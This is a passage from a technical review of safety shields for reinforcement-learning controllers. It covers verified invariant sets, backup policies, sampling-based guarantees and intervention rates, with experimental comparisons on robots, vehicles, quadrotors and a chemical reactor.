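A smaller ε means a less restrictive shield. Their theorem gives this guarantee with confidence 1 − β if

N ≥ (2/ε)( ln(1/β) + 1 )

For β = 10⁻¹⁶, this requires 379 samples for ε = 0.2, 757 for ε = 0.1 and 7,569 for ε = 0.01.

The reasoning is the same as for testing a set with rollouts, except that safe and unsafe runs swap roles. For ε = 0.1, the sample-size formula given there would reduce the number of samples required from 757 to 350.

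Park and colleagues tested the shield on a simulated robot among obstacles. They fixed the robot's speed and heading, placed it at each point of a fine grid, and counted the positions where the shield intervened. They also compared two ways of sampling the sequences. Their own method can spread samples over several escape routes, such as left and right of an obstacle, while the older cross-entropy method concentrates them around one.

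| Samples | ε | Interventions, several routes | Interventions, one route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 379 | 0.2 | 4,717 | 5,794 |
| 757 | 0.1 | 4,672 | 5,730 |
| 7,569 | 0.01 | 4,549 | 5,601 |

Drawing twenty times as many samples reduced interventions by less than 4%. Changing the sampling method made a much larger difference, since the older method led to about 23% more interventions at the same ε. Two shields can thus have the same guarantee and differ considerably in permissiveness, because ε refers to each shield's own sampling distribution. If that distribution rarely produces the safe sequences, an override looks justified even though they exist. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is not an absolute measure of restrictiveness.

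Their second experiment comes closer to one. A learned policy controlled the speeds of several vehicles at a crossing without traffic lights, in 100 test cases for each number of vehicles.

| Vehicles | Cases with a collision, no shield | Cases with an intervention | Cases with a collision, shield on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4% | 8% | 0% |
| 4 | 12% | 21% | 0% |
| 5 | 15% | 38% | 0% |

With five vehicles, the shield intervened in 38% of cases, including 23% in which the learned policy would have kept every vehicle safe. The other 15% would have ended in a crash. A least restrictive shield would not have intervened in the 23%, because every action in a deterministic simulation run that stays safe to the end is safe. Engineers can therefore find some unnecessary interventions without knowing the maximal set, by repeating each run in simulation with the shield off. The count is a lower limit,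 because the shield may also have intervened too early in the cases that would have crashed.

### Better interventions with the same set

Shields that rely on the same verified set can still differ in when they intervene and what action they take instead of the agent's. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* that these design choices have received relatively little attention.

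One option is to change when the backup policy must be able to take over. Under the usual recovery rule, which Bastani introduced as model predictive shielding, the shield checks whether the backup policy could take over after one more step of the learned policy. But a takeover that is impossible after one step may be possible after twenty, for instance once a robot has passed a narrow stretch. The gatekeeper method simulates running the current controller for various lengths of time before the backup policy takes over, and continues with the controller if any of these runs is safe. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper accepts every state that model predictive shielding accepts, and possibly more, because one step is among the lengths it tries.

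They compared the methods in a simulated hallway. An obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly sweeps through it at twice the robot's top speed, and the robot can shelter in a side pocket. The comparison included a third method, the backup control barrier function, which applies the allowed action closest to the proposed one. All three methods used the same backup policy and the same final invariant set.

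| Method | Time steps with the original controller | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Backup control barrier function | 28.8% | no |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | no |
| gatekeeper | 87.5% | yes |

The first two methods kept sending the robot back to the pocket. With gatekeeper, it waited for the obstacle to pass once and then drove to the goal. The averages come from only five trials. Gatekeeper also has to predict the original controller's behaviour up to 10 seconds ahead and the obstacle's motion up to 22 seconds ahead, because the backup run adds 12 seconds. Such predictions are harder outside a simulation.

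A shield can also account for later interventions when it chooses replacement actions. Choosing the safe action closest to the proposed one minimises the present correction but may cause larger ones later. In the scalar system, if the learned policy always proposes +1, a shield that chooses the closest safe action lets the state rise to 5. The only safe action there is u = −1, so the shield has to change the proposal by 2 at every later step. Holding the state at 1 would take u = −0.2, a change of only 1.2 at each step.

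*Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network to estimate the total future correction from each state. The shield balances this estimate against the present correction, but strictly enforces the original safety condition, so errors in the network cannot make the shield unsafe. In simulations of a quadrotor flying past two obstacles from 100 starting states, the average total correction, measured as a sum of squares, fell from 200.5 with the closest-action shield to 101.3 with this one. Planning 15 steps ahead reduced it to 83.8, but took 25 milliseconds per step instead of 3.3.

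This shield sometimes changes an action that is already safe to avoid larger changes later. So it breaks the second condition for a least restrictive shield, even though it halves the total correction. Autenrieb and colleagues trained the network for one fixed controller and one arrangement of obstacles. The policy keeps changing during reinforcement learning, so the estimate would have to change with it.

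The third approach replaces the abrupt switch with a gradual one. The method that Cao and colleagues propose, AutoSafe, applies the mixture

u = (1 − λ) u_learned + λ u_backup

The weight λ is 0 at the centre of a fixed ellipsoid and rises to 1 at a safety boundary. Training also adjusts how late the rise begins. Halfway to the boundary, as measured by the ellipsoid's quadratic function, λ may be 0.38 if the rise begins early but only 0.08 if it begins late.

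They designed AutoSafe this way because an abrupt override can hinder learning. While the backup policy is in control, the executed action does not depend on the action the agent proposes, so the agent learns little about how to improve its proposals. In one experiment, the backup policy pulled a cart towards the centre of its track, while the task was to balance a pole 10 or 20 centimetres from the centre. With abrupt switching, the intervention rate stopped falling after about 20,000 steps and the learned estimates of future reward became unstable. This is consistent with the theorem of Oh and colleagues, which applies only if the learning algorithm converges.

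The table compares AutoSafe with a Simplex-style switch on four simulated tasks. Each entry gives the average return over five seeds, with the average number of violations in brackets.

| Task | Abrupt switch | AutoSafe |
|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 384.5 (0) | 477.7 (0) |
| Blood glucose control | −124.0 (0) | −131.2 (0) |
| Quadrotor | 17.5 (50) | 740.8 (0) |
| Four-legged robot | 1,880.5 (0.2) | 2,015.2 (0) |

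AutoSafe's gain in reward over the abrupt switch is very large for the quadrotor. For the four-legged robot it is small compared with the variation between seeds, and in glucose control the switch did slightly better. AutoSafe changes nearly every action at least slightly, so it would score as extremely restrictive on a measure that counts unchanged actions, even on the tasks where it earned more reward.

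## Whether a small set makes a shield restrictive

One explanation for a shield that overrides too often is that its verified set is too small. The argument has three premises:

- The shield lets the learned policy act only where it can certify a return to the verified set.
- A smaller verified set makes fewer states certifiable.
- For complex systems, engineers can verify only small sets.

The argument concludes that shields for complex systems will often override the learned policy. Goodall and Belardinelli reach a similar conclusion from an experiment with a hopping robot. The argument also relies on the unstated premise that the task takes the learned policy outside the certified region. A robot that only has to stand still may need no overrides even if the set is tiny.

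Any shield that follows the recovery rule certifies a return to the verified set by design. Other shields may instead certify an action by finding a plan that returns the system to an earlier safe state. Whether the remaining premises hold depends on the system, the backup policy and the task.

### The hopping robot

The experiment used Hopper-v5, a standard benchmark in which the one-legged robot described earlier has to hop forward without falling. The robot earns one point for each step it stays upright, plus a bonus for forward speed, and an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps. A state is safe if the torso is at least 0.7 above the ground and leans by no more than 0.2 radians, and none of the eleven state coordinates exceeds 100 in absolute value.

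The backup policy was an LQR controller for standing still, and the recovery horizon was 100 steps. The verified set was the box described earlier, cut from the last ellipsoid that passed the test with 256 rollouts.

The shield overrode the learned policy at every step, and the backup policy kept the robot upright. The robot earned a return of 1,000, with one point per step and none for moving forward. Goodall and Belardinelli describe the verified set as extremely small compared with the robot's operating range. They conclude that a shield's performance depends critically on the backup policy and the size of the set, and that verifying large enough sets for such robots remains an open problem.

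The evidence that this shield was restrictive is its intervention rate. The return doesn't show how much the shield reduced reward, because none of the other methods tested hopped well either. Two earlier shields also earned 1,000. CPO averaged 1,005, with 97.6% of episodes safe, so it gained almost nothing from forward speed. PPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts the penalty for violations during training, averaged 624 and broke a constraint in every episode.

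The experiment also doesn't isolate the set's size as the cause. The backup policy kept the robot close to its equilibrium, where recovery should be easiest, and the shield still certified nothing. The predicted ellipsoids may have been too wide to fit in the box, as in the earlier example, or the learned policy may have proposed torques from which the backup policy could not recover.

An engineer could distinguish between these explanations by submitting the backup policy's own action to the shield while the robot stands near its equilibrium. If the shield rejects even that action, the learned policy is not the problem, and the engineer needs narrower predictions or a wider set. If the shield accepts it, the engineer can next examine how far the learned policy's actions take the robot from states that the backup policy can handle.

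### From the maximal set to the box

A method like the one for the hopping robot can lose volume at four stages. The backup policy may not keep the system inside the maximal set from every state in it. The ellipsoid may not match the shape of the smaller set that the policy can keep invariant. The doubling algorithm may stop below the largest invariant size, and the box cuts off most of the ellipsoid.

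The robot's maximal set is unknown, but eleven independent copies of the scalar system give an idea of the scale. Each copy has its own action, there is no disturbance, and the backup policy is u = −0.7x, clipped to ±1. The table assumes the algorithm tests each size exactly.

| Set | Limit along each axis | Share of the maximal set's volume |
|---|---|---|
| Maximal control invariant set | 5 | 100% |
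| Largest set that this backup policy keeps invariant | 5 | 100% |
| Largest invariant ellipsoid | 5 | 0.09% |
| Largest size that the doubling algorithm accepts | 4 | 0.008% |
| Inscribed box | 1.21 | 0.000016% |

The backup policy loses nothing in this example, because it applies the strongest correction wherever the system needs it. For a legged robot, this stage may cause the largest loss, because a linear controller designed for standing still cannot take a step to recover from a stumble, as a person would.

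Replacing a ball with the largest box inside it loses a fraction of the volume that depends only on the number of coordinates, n. The box extends 1/√n of the radius from the center along each axis, so it contains 64% of the ball's volume in two dimensions, 20% in four and 0.2% in eleven. For an ellipsoid, these percentages are upper limits, because a box with sides parallel to the coordinate axes fits less well if the ellipsoid is tilted.

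An engineer could avoid this last loss by keeping the ellipsoid. The shield does not need flat sides to check that a predicted ellipsoid lies inside a verified one, because that check is a small convex problem. In eleven dimensions, keeping the ellipsoid would multiply the verified set's volume by about 500 and its reach along each axis by at least 3.3.

Testing by sampling can also make the set too large. With 256 random rollouts per size, the doubling algorithm would accept c = 32 about 93% of the time in this example, because trajectories from only 0.03% of that ball's volume leave it. The accepted ball would have nearly four times the volume of the largest invariant ball. The box inside it would still be invariant, but only because the eleven copies do not affect each other.

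The premise that engineers can verify only small sets for complex systems therefore reflects the limits of many current methods more than the systems themselves. Modares and colleagues similarly argue that existing methods certify only small parts of a prescribed set because they cancel the nonlinear terms or replace them with a worst-case bound. Their method tolerated nonlinear terms up to 188 times larger than those a method based on Lipschitz bounds tolerated on the same prescribed set.

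### What the guarantee is worth when the set was only sampled

The theoretical 90% safety bound for the hopping robot depends on the backup policy keeping the verified set invariant, which Goodall and Belardinelli tested with rollouts but did not prove.

This gap made no difference in the experiment because the learned policy never acted. Each episode in effect ran only the backup policy, starting within 0.005 of the standing position in every coordinate. The perfect safety record is good evidence that the LQR controller can hold the robot upright from there, but no evidence that the shield can distinguish safe proposals from unsafe ones, since it rejected them all.

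The gap would matter once a better shield let the learned policy act. The robot would then reach parts of the verified set that these episodes never visited, and its safety would depend on the backup policy working there too. Before making such a shield more permissive, an engineer should therefore replace the sampled set with a proven one, or at least test the sampled set much more thoroughly.

### The same set with different tasks

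Goodall and Belardinelli tested their shield on nine other tasks. The table compares it with CPO and with the better of two earlier shields, model predictive shielding and its dynamic version. The earlier shields used the exact dynamics and ran without disturbances or sensor noise. All three shields completed every evaluation episode safely at the end of training.

| Task | Verified set | Return, this shield | Return, better earlier shield | Return, CPO | Safe episodes, CPO |
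|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | around the upright pole | 200 | 200 | 200 | 100% |
| Move the cart as well | around the upright pole | 30.7 | 65.1 | 152 | 98% |
| Mountain car | around the valley floor | 91.3 | 85.1 | −30.4 | 99.5% |
| Obstacle 1 | all states | 32.2 | 32.7 | 32.5 | 100% |
| Obstacle 2 | all states | 22.9 | 20.2 | 15.3 | 94% |
| Obstacle 3 | all states | 4.7 | 4.3 | 8.6 | 90% |
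| Obstacle 4 | all states | 15.5 | 11.3 | 8.6 | 92% |
| Road, one dimension | whole safe set | 23.0 | 22.8 | 22.9 | 97% |
| Road, two dimensions | whole safe set | 23.9 | 24.0 | 24.0 | 97% |
| Hopping robot | sampled box | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,005 | 98% |

The two cart tasks are the most informative pair because they share the dynamics, the backup policy and the verified set, and differ only in the reward. When the agent only had to balance the pole, it reached the maximum return of 200 with the shield. When it also had to move the cart, its return fell to 30.7, about a fifth of CPO's. The size of the set therefore cannot by itself determine how much a shield reduces the return.

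The paper's main text describes the second task as reaching a velocity of 0.1, while its appendix gives a reward for a position of at least 0.1. The cart can move 2.4 to each side, so it has enough room in either version. The earlier shields also earned far less reward than CPO, although they used the exact dynamics, so uncertainty about the dynamics is probably not the main cause of the gap. A more likely cause is the backup policy, which always pulls the cart back to the middle. Differences between the learning algorithms may also explain some of the gap.

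In the road tasks, where a vehicle has to reach a goal under a speed limit, the verified set was the whole safe set. The returns were within about 1% of the best that any method earned, including methods that broke the speed limit. This agrees with the theorem that a least restrictive shield does not reduce reward. However, as explained earlier, the linear backup policy does not keep that set invariant, so these tasks are an imperfect test of the theorem.

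Mountain car shows that a task need not take place inside the verified set. The car's engine is too weak to drive straight up the hill, so the car has to swing back and forth to gain speed without hitting a wall on the left. The backup policy brings it back to the valley floor, the opposite of what the task requires. The shielded agent still earned the highest return of all the methods, because the shield only had to check that the backup policy could still bring the car back.

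The obstacle tasks show that a large set does not guarantee a high return. The verified set nominally contained every state, but in the third layout the shielded agent earned a return of only 4.7, while PPO-Lagrangian earned 33.4 by breaking the constraints in most episodes. CPO did not do much better than the shield, and the results varied widely between training runs, so the layout may be hard to learn safely.

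None of these comparisons varies only the size of the set. That experiment would be easy to run on the cart. An engineer could shrink the verified set in stages, prove each version invariant under the same backup policy, and record the intervention rate and the return.

### A reactor with a known maximal set

An earlier paper, *Control invariant set enhanced reinforcement learning for process control* (Bo, Yin and Liu, 2023), avoided the problem of a small set by computing the maximal control invariant set for a simulated chemical reactor. The reactor is a stirred tank with a reaction that releases heat, and the controller sets the coolant temperature. The state consists of the reactant's concentration and the temperature in the tank, which has to stay between 345 and 355 K. Because the state has only two coordinates, a graph-based algorithm could compute the maximal set, which spans the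 whole temperature range but only part of the concentration range.

They used this set during training as well as in the shield. Every practice run started inside the set, and if the agent left it, the agent received a penalty and the simulator put the state back so that the agent could try again. After 10,000 practice runs, policies trained this way left the set in 8.4% of test runs on average without the shield. Policies trained with only the physical limits left it in 34.3% of test runs, and in 14.6% after five times as much training.

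With a shield that checked the next state, the system stayed in the set in all 10,000 test runs. When the shield rejected an action, it first retrained the policy on that mistake and used a table of safe actions only if retraining failed. Tested without the shield, the policy left the set in 7.9% of runs before retraining and 0.02% after. A shield with a good set can therefore come to intervene less often if the agent learns from each rejection.

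*Control invariant set enhanced safe reinforcement learning* (Bo, Agyeman and colleagues, 2023) added disturbances, which made the set smaller. Policies trained with this robust set failed in 6.4% of test runs, so the smaller set did not make the training less effective. The shield kept every run inside the set when it checked the worst disturbance, but let 28 of 10,000 runs leave when it checked only the predicted state. The reward in these tests was for staying in the set, so the tests could not show how useful the states removed from it would have been.

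The lost states became valuable when Bo and colleagues rewarded their agents for converting more of the reactant in the reactor. The best steady state was at 354.98 K, only 0.02 K below the temperature limit. The trained agents settled far from it, which Bo and colleagues attribute to the penalty for leaving the set. A robust controller could not have stayed at that state anyway, because the temperature of the incoming liquid could vary by up to 2 K. When the most profitable state lies at the edge of the constraints, even a slightly smaller set reduces the reward.

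### What a longer recovery can make up for

Shrinking the verified set never makes more states certifiable if the backup policy, the recovery horizon and the model stay the same. Any run that reaches the smaller set has also reached the larger one, and the backup policy keeps it there. But the number of certifiable states may hardly fall if the shield allows a few more steps to recover.

The eleven copies of the scalar system show how large this effect can be. The verified set is the box from the earlier table and has less than 0.00002% of the maximal set's volume.

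| Recovery steps | Limit along each axis | Share of the maximal set certified |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.21 | 0.000016% |
| 5 | 3.48 | 1.8% |
| 10 | 4.39 | 24% |
| 20 | 4.90 | 80% |
| 40 | 5.00 | 99% |

Near the equilibrium, this backup policy halves every deviation at each step. Making the verified set a thousand times narrower in every direction would therefore add only ten recovery steps, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, but in eleven dimensions it would reduce the set's volume by a factor of 10³³. The volume of the verified set is a very poor guide to how restrictive the shield will be.

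Prediction errors limit this tradeoff, because no recovery horizon is long enough once the predictions are wider than the verified set, as in the earlier example.

Longer recoveries also take more time to check. Goodall and Belardinelli report that there is usually a horizon beyond which more steps make no significant difference. At that horizon the shield has certified nearly every state from which the backup policy can recover, and only a better backup policy or better predictions can add more states.

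### How far the backup policy reaches

Yun and colleagues left their small verified set unchanged and compared two backup policies for returning to it, a conventional hand-designed policy and a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. The training reward was βᴺ, with β below 1, if the system reached the verified set safely after N steps, and zero otherwise. The network therefore learned to return safely and as quickly as possible.

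In the first task, a vehicle tries to follow a winding path that leaves its lane. In the second, a quadrotor with ten state coordinates tries to follow a vertical loop whose top is half a metre above a ceiling it must not cross. All the policies in the table completed every test episode safely.

| Measure | Hand-designed backup policy | Learned backup policy |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle: measure of states that can return safely | 0.23 | 0.33 |
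| Vehicle: sideways error | 0.97 m | 0.53 m |
| Quadrotor: relevant states that can return safely | 60% | 84% |
| Quadrotor: the same, near the ceiling | 35.5% | 69.3% |
| Quadrotor: position error | 1.34 m | 0.59 m |

Some error is unavoidable because the reference path leaves the safe set. A vehicle that followed the path exactly to the edge of the lane and then waited there would still have a sideways error of about 0.35 m. The learned backup policy therefore removed roughly 70% of the avoidable error without changing the verified set.

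When the vehicle's learned policy was allowed a longer recovery, the certified region on the 5 m/s cross-section contained 98.2% of the maximal set computed by Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. A tiny verified set can therefore be enough for a nearly least restrictive shield when the backup policy is good.

The quadrotor has almost as many coordinates as the hopping robot, so a high-dimensional state does not in itself make a shield restrictive. The comparison is limited, however, because Yun and colleagues assumed known, deterministic and smooth dynamics, while the hopping robot's foot repeatedly hits the ground and its shield relied on dynamics learned from noisy data. Yun and colleagues' shield also replaces an unsafe action with the closest one it can certify, which may lose less reward than switching completely to the backup policy.

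### Improving the backup policy

Training the backup policy is the most promising remedy when a good simulator is available. Yun and colleagues trained one in 14 minutes for the vehicle and about 40 minutes for the quadrotor, using one graphics processor. As with Bastani's recovery policy, the trained policy needs no separate proof.

A neural backup policy is harder to combine with the shield of Goodall and Belardinelli, because the shield would then generally have to sample its predictions. An intermediate option is to use several linear controllers, each with its own region, where the fast formulas for linear policies still apply.

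### Several sets in better positions

An engineer can also verify sets around several equilibria. For the pole on a cart, shifting one verified set along the track, as Bastani did, would let the backup policy stop the cart near its current position instead of bringing it back to the middle. This could recover much of the reward lost in the cart-moving task, although nobody has tested it in that experiment.

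Modares and colleagues describe how to connect such sets into a route for a robot among obstacles. They cover the free space with a chain of overlapping, flat-sided regions and place each region's equilibrium in its overlap with the next. Each region's controller brings the robot into that overlap, where the next controller takes over. A region is only a candidate invariant set until a proof shows that its controller keeps it invariant. Narrow gaps between obstacles may also leave little room for the overlaps.

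Verified sets around several standing positions may not help the hopping robot much, because a hop passes through states far from any equilibrium. A verified set around the whole repeating motion would suit it better, with a backup policy that keeps the robot hopping steadily. Natarajan and colleagues built funnels that similarly lead a walking robot back to a gait, but the only evidence for them comes from simulations.

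### Planning a return to an earlier state

A planner can replace both the fixed backup policy and the verified set. In *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control*, Pflueger and Everett (2025) simulate the proposed action and then search for a sequence of actions that brings the system back to where it was. They assume that a system can never leave an unsafe state, so if the new state has a way back to a known safe state, it must be safe too.

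The planner has to return only to within a tolerance of the earlier state, and this tolerance strongly affects permissiveness. Pflueger and Everett simulated 300,000 ten-step runs of a robot among fifteen obstacles and compared each decision with the true answer. The method rejected 264,064 safe actions with a tolerance of 0.075 and 27,974 with a tolerance of 0.15. It never accepted an unsafe action at either setting.

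The larger tolerance also weakens the guarantee, because a state close to a safe one may itself be unsafe. The method rejects safe actions that the robot cannot undo, such as driving down a step it cannot climb back up. If no proposed action passes, the method ends the run and resets the environment, which is easy in a simulator but may not be possible for a real machine.

### Choosing only among safe controllers

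The last remedy changes what the learned policy can propose. In *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes*, Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026) let the agent choose from a table of feedback controllers for a quadcopter with fourteen state coordinates. If every controller in the table keeps the same safe set invariant, any sequence of choices is safe and the system needs no shield.

The trained policy and three others that chose some or all of their controllers at random each completed 40 simulated flights without breaking a limit. The trained policy had an average return of −1,873 and changed controllers 27 times per flight, while the fully random one had an average return of −2,353 and changed controllers 987 times in 1,000 steps. With no failures in 40 flights, each policy's failure rate could still be as high as about 7% at 95% confidence.

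The proof has a gap because it uses a different matrix P, and therefore a different family of invariant ellipsoids, for each controller. An ellipsoid that is invariant under one controller may not be invariant under another, so switching can take the system out of both. For example, the matrix with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.6) is stable, and so is the matrix with rows (0.5, 0) and (2, 0.6). But if a system alternates between them, its distance from the equilibrium can grow by a factor of about 4.6 every two steps.

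Either a single P that works for every controller in the table or a proven minimum time between switches would close the gap. To meet either condition, an engineer might have to remove some of the more aggressive controllers. The intervention rate would remain zero because there is no shield. But every controller in the table steers the quadcopter along the same path to the same hovering position, so the agent can improve how it flies that path but cannot choose a different path or destination.
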